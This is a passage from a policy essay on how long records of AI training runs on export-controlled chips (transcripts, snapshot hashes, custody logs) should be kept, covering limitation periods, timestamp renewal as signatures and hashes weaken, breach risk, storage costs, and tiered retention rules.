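Large training runs make this harder. A run on 4,030 chips has a single transcript, but each chip has its own destruction date. Under the life-plus-five rule, the company would have to keep the transcript until five years after the last of those chips was scrapped. If one chip were still working in a university laboratory, the company would have to keep the transcript even if all the others had been scrapped years earlier.

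An exporter may also destroy its records before a change in how someone uses the chip makes them relevant. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, such a change can create a licence requirement after the original export, according to National Law Review. Suppose an exporter ships chips to a data centre in December 2026 and hears nothing more about them. It could destroy its notes on the centre's customers in December 2031. If the centre takes on a restricted customer in 2033, investigators may want to know what the centre originally told the exporter, but the notes may be gone.

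### Five years or ten

Retention periods often follow limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a case. The five-year retention period for export records matches the five-year limit for prosecutions and penalties, according to an official form description reposted by Class Weekly.

In April 2024 the US Congress doubled the limitation period for most sanctions violations to ten years. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then raised its record-keeping requirement from five years to ten to match (*Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, 2025). Mondaq's *Congress Doubles the Statute of Limitations for Sanctions Violations* points out that anyone buying a company subject to these laws will now need to ask for ten years of documents. A similar rule for chips would give buyers of AI companies a reason to check that the usage records exist.

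The limitation period for export control violations may also be lengthened. A Commerce Department official said in March 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had discussed a longer period, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Had 'Discussions' About Increasing Statute of Limitations for Export Violations* (2025). U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8202* (2026), a House bill from April, would set it at ten years, and a Senate bill introduced that August, U.S. Congress' *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), has the same aim. The House bill would change only the deadline for bringing a case. Unless the bureau separately lengthened its record-keeping period, exporters could destroy evidence after five years even though investigators had ten years to bring a case.

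If the record-date rule required ten years instead of five, the company would have to keep the records of the 2026 run until July 2036, whether it shredded the chip in 2027 or sold it. The records would then be available on both of the investigator's dates. A longer fixed period can therefore provide much of the benefit of a period tied to the chip's life, without anyone having to track the chip. But an investigator who asked in 2038 could find the records gone, whereas the life-plus-five rule would still require the company to have them if the chip had lasted until 2034.

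### The case for outliving the chip

The argument for keeping records after a chip is destroyed is that a model trained on it can outlast it. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a model in breach of a rule, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on consumer GPUs, since running a model needs much less communication between chips than training it. A model from 2026 could still be in use in 2036, two years after the chip is shredded.

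Examining the model itself would show investigators what it can do, but they could not reliably learn from it who trained it, when, or on what data. To establish those facts, they could compare the model with a checkpoint in a training transcript, then use the snapshots and hashes to tie the transcript to particular chips and dates.

The next premise is that violations may surface late. The random sampling in Shavit's inspections would miss some forbidden runs, especially if the owner sold the chips before the inspectors arrived. This premise is less obvious than the last, because the inspections are supposed to find a forbidden run within months. If they work, few questions should be left by 2033.

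Inspectors' methods may also improve. Shavit points out that an owner has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests inspectors will use, and that inspectors could build up a secret collection of tests. A forged transcript that passed every test in 2027 might fail a better one in 2036. Inspectors can't run new tests on hashes alone, which is a strong reason to keep some transcripts and snapshots too.

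The last premise is that scrapping a chip must not erase the evidence of what it did, as it could under the life-only rule. This premise supports keeping records after the chip is destroyed, but it doesn't show that the retention period should depend on the chip's life, because a plain ten-year period from the end of the run would also satisfy it.

A future treaty could make old records more valuable. The Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department's record of exported chips optional, but Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades and would let people keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish lawful old models from forbidden new ones. A reliably dated hash from before the ban could help a company prove that its model was old enough.

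### What nobody can check after the chip has gone

An inspector who has the chip can read its serial number, have it sign a random number, and look for signs of tampering, but can do none of this once the chip has been shredded.

Suppose that in 2036 researchers find a way to make a particular chip skip its snapshots without leaving any damage that inspectors knew to look for in 2034. Inspectors could re-examine the chips that still exist, but for a shredded chip they would have only the signed log. A valid signature would show that someone had signed the log with the chip's key, but not that the firmware had recorded everything.

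Trust in the log would then depend on earlier signatures by the chip, the buyer and seller, and the witness to the final reading. The witness should therefore record what they examined, with photographs and the result of each tamper check, so that a later investigator can judge whether the witness would have noticed a particular attack. Inspectors could also keep a few intact chips from each batch in a sealed store for later tests. The store would need good security because anyone who stole those chips could use them.

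Inspectors may also lack the hardware to rerun parts of a transcript. Shavit expects maintaining trusted clusters compatible with the original chips to be hard. By 2036, inspectors may have to rerun a job from 2026 on a much newer chip, and the results would probably differ more from the recorded checkpoints than they would on the original chips. If inspectors widened the tolerance to allow for this, a forged transcript would be more likely to pass. They could avoid the problem by keeping a small cluster of old chips, since they rerun only parts of each job.

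### How signatures and hashes age

A digital signature is good evidence only while nobody but the signer could have made it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. As computers and mathematics improve, a forger may be able to work out the private key from the public one. A thief might also extract the private key from the chip. Either person could then sign a false record in 2036 and date it 2026.

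Hash functions weaken too, when researchers learn how to produce two different files with the same hash.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is an internet standard for archives that may have to prove the age of their files for 30 years or more, even if the algorithms protecting those files weaken. Its examples of dates when algorithms stop being valid are 1998 for 768-bit keys in the RSA signature system, 2008 for 1,024-bit RSA keys, and 2010 for the hash function SHA-1. These examples are nearly 20 years old and are a poor guide to today's algorithms, but they suggest that records kept from 2026 to 2039 may outlast the algorithms that protect them. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in wide use today.

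A shredded chip can't sign anything again, so the archive has to protect the old signature by having it timestamped. A timestamping authority is an organisation that signs a statement that a particular hash existed at a particular time. Before the authority's signature weakens, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one.

For the invented chip, the sequence could go like this:

1. In 2029 the chip signs its reading at the sale, and the registry has the reading timestamped the same day.
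2. In 2033 experts warn that the authority's signature algorithm will soon be unsafe. The registry has the 2029 timestamp covered by a new one that uses a stronger algorithm.
3. In 2036 an investigator checks the newest timestamp, which is still sound. It proves that the 2029 timestamp existed in 2033, before anyone could have forged it.
4. The 2029 timestamp in turn proves that the reading existed in 2029, when the chip's signature was still secure.

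The registry has to renew the timestamp before the old algorithm fails. Once it has failed, a forger could have made both the reading and its timestamp, so a new timestamp would prove only that they existed on the day of renewal.

One timestamp can cover millions of files. The archive hashes each file, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash is left. Only this last hash, the root of what is called a hash tree, needs a timestamp. With 10 million chip logs, the tree would have about 24 levels, so the archive would need 24 other hashes, or 768 bytes, to prove that one log was in it. Gondrom and colleagues note that deleting one file does not affect the proofs for the others, so a registry could delete one company's expired records and keep everyone else's.

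A weak hash function causes more trouble than a weak signature. Getting a new timestamp for the old timestamp is no longer enough, because a forger might find a different file that fits the old tree. The archive has to hash every file again with a new function $\mathcal{H}'$. For a file $d$ with a chain of earlier timestamps $T$, it calculates

$$h' = \mathcal{H}'\big(\mathcal{H}'(d) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{H}'(T)\big)$$

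and builds a new tree from the results.

This procedure needs the files themselves. The registry can easily do it for the logs, because it or another custodian has them. But the company that trained the model probably still has the snapshots, and it could not rehash them alone because it might substitute other files. An auditor would have to check every snapshot against its old hash before the old hash function became unsafe, which means reading the whole archive.

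The danger may be smaller than it sounds. To cheat after the event, the company would need a second file that matched a hash already on record, which is much harder than creating two new files with the same hash. Researchers can easily create such pairs for MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, but nobody has published a practical way to create a file that matches an existing MD5 hash.

Chip designers could also have the firmware record two hashes of each snapshot, made with different functions, so that a forger would need one file that matched both. This would increase a chip's six-year log from about 7 kilobytes to only 14. Gondrom and colleagues similarly advise archives to keep at least two separate sets of timestamp evidence, with different algorithms and different authorities, because people may discover a weakness only after forgers have begun to exploit it.

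If an archive timestamps an encrypted file, the proof covers only those exact bytes, so it no longer applies once the file is re-encrypted with a stronger method. This would affect chip logs encrypted with an auditor's key. One solution is to have a notary decrypt the file, re-encrypt it, and certify that the contents are the same.

Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents an open-source tool that can carry out both kinds of renewal, so a registry would not have to write all the software itself. Making sure that someone is still keeping track when a renewal falls due is harder.

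### The case against

Keeping training transcripts for years is a security risk because they contain most of what a competitor would want to know. AI companies' secrets tend to lose value quickly, and the settings of a 2026 model may interest nobody in 2036, but the training data could stay sensitive for much longer, especially if it included medical records or a company's private code. Hashes reveal far less, so the risk comes mainly from keeping the transcripts themselves.

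The risk of a breach grows with time. If an archive had a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance over five years would be

$$1-0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

and over 13 years about 12%. A thief could also copy encrypted files in 2028 and wait for someone to break the encryption. Dividing the decryption key between two organisations would make theft harder, but it would not help once the encryption itself had failed. The only complete protection is to delete the contents, which is a good reason to keep fewer of them.

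Data-protection law may require deletion anyway. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose, and training data taken from the web contains many names. A legal duty to keep records can justify a longer period, but the duty must come from EU or member-state law, so a US rule would not be enough. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *OFAC Final Rule Extends Recordkeeping Requirements to 10 Years* (2025), the US sanctions regulator OFAC has said that a conflict with shorter EU retention periods would not excuse a company from the agency's ten-year rule. An AI company operating in both places could face the same conflict over its transcripts.

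The EU could set its own retention period for training records. A hash tree would also help with individual requests for deletion. If the chip had logged the root of a tree covering the training data, the company could delete one person's document, keep its hash, and still prove that the remaining documents were the original ones. An inspector could no longer rerun the training steps that had used the deleted document, but could rerun others.

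The objection about relevance is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data quickly increase what developers can do with a given amount of computation. A model that needed a forbidden amount of computation in 2026 might need only a permitted amount by 2036, and by then people may no longer care who trained the original.

But investigators may want to punish a violation even if the model has become obsolete, and a violation that caused harm in 2028 would still matter to its victims. The argument also assumes that AI keeps advancing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would limit new models to about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. If such a treaty held, earlier models could remain among the most capable for decades, and their records would stay relevant for as long.

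### What long retention would cost

Storing the hashes costs almost nothing. Six years of hashes would take up about 7 kilobytes per chip, or 70 gigabytes for 10 million chips, which would fit on a phone. The full snapshots could take up to 17.5 terabytes per chip, or 175 million terabytes for all 10 million.

If archive storage costs $1 per terabyte a month, storing the hashes would cost less than a dollar a year, although the registry would also have to pay for staff, backups and timestamps. Storing the snapshots would cost up to $2.1 billion a year.

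The cost looks less alarming for a single large run. If 4,030 H100s train for a year and each takes 36.5 snapshots of up to 80 gigabytes, the total is about 11,800 terabytes. Storing that would cost about $141,000 a year:

| Retention | Storage cost | Share of the cost of renting the chips for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.7 million | 0.7% |
| 13 years | $1.8 million | 1.9% |

The last column uses the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, at which the run would cost about $97 million. Checkpoints would add to the storage bill, since each may take up several terabytes. Shavit says companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, and the overhead of even 13 years of storage is close to 1%. But the duty to keep transcripts would also cover small jobs and be a bigger burden for a university than for a leading AI company.

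The company could save most of this money by deleting most of the snapshots after a few years. Keeping a random 1% of the run's roughly 147,000 snapshots would leave about 1,470, which would take up 118 terabytes and cost about $1,400 a year. An inspector needs only a handful to tie a transcript to the chips. The company must not choose which ones to keep, since it could discard those from the most incriminating days. The registry could draw the sample and announce it only when the full retention period ended.

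### Different periods for different records

The objections about secrecy and cost apply strongly to snapshot contents and transcripts, but only weakly to hashes and custody entries. A single retention period for everything would therefore be either too short for the hashes or too long for the contents. For the invented chip, separate periods could work like this:

| Records of the 2026 run | Retention period | Expiry if shredded in 2034 | Expiry if shredded in 2027 |
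|---|---|---|---|
| Custody entries | At least as long as the hashes | 2039 or later | 2036 or later |
| Hashes | Ten years from the end of the run or five years after the chip's destruction, whichever is later | 2039 | 2036 |
| Full set of snapshots | Five years from the end of the run | 2031 | 2031 |
| Random 1% of snapshots, and the transcript | The same as the hashes, but only for the largest runs | 2039 | 2036 |

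Investigators need the custody entries for as long as they need the hashes, because without those entries they could not tell whose work a hash represented. The serial number of a destroyed chip should stay on file permanently. Current BIS export rules specifically require exporters to keep the serial numbers of certain firearms, but they have no such requirement for AI chips, and they exempt most warranty certificates from record-keeping. An exporter would have to keep a chip's serial number only if it appeared in some other document that the rules cover.

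Limiting the long period for transcripts to the largest runs would spare universities and small companies. Lawmakers could use an existing threshold, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would have five years to check that a company had not passed off a large run as a small one, after which a mistake could be impossible to correct.

Another option is to tie the transcript's retention period to the model instead of the chip. New York tried something similar in its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to keep full copies of their safety protocols for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years, according to National Law Review. She signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier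 AI Models*. If a developer redacts a published report, the amended law requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A retention period tied to a model's deployment follows the source of the risk more closely than one tied to a chip. But a developer knows only when it stopped offering the model. If it published the weights or someone stole them, other people could keep using the model indefinitely, and the countdown might never start. Lawmakers could start the countdown when the developer withdraws the model, with the ten-year period as a minimum.

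However long the retention periods are, an investigator needs a way to extend them. Under BIS's rules, once any government agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the normal retention period has ended. With a similar rule for chips, an investigator who asked in January 2031 about the 2026 run could save the full set of snapshots, which would otherwise expire six months later. The request would have to reach everyone who holds part of the evidence. Otherwise, a cloud company might keep its billing records while its former tenant, unaware of the request, deleted the transcript on schedule.
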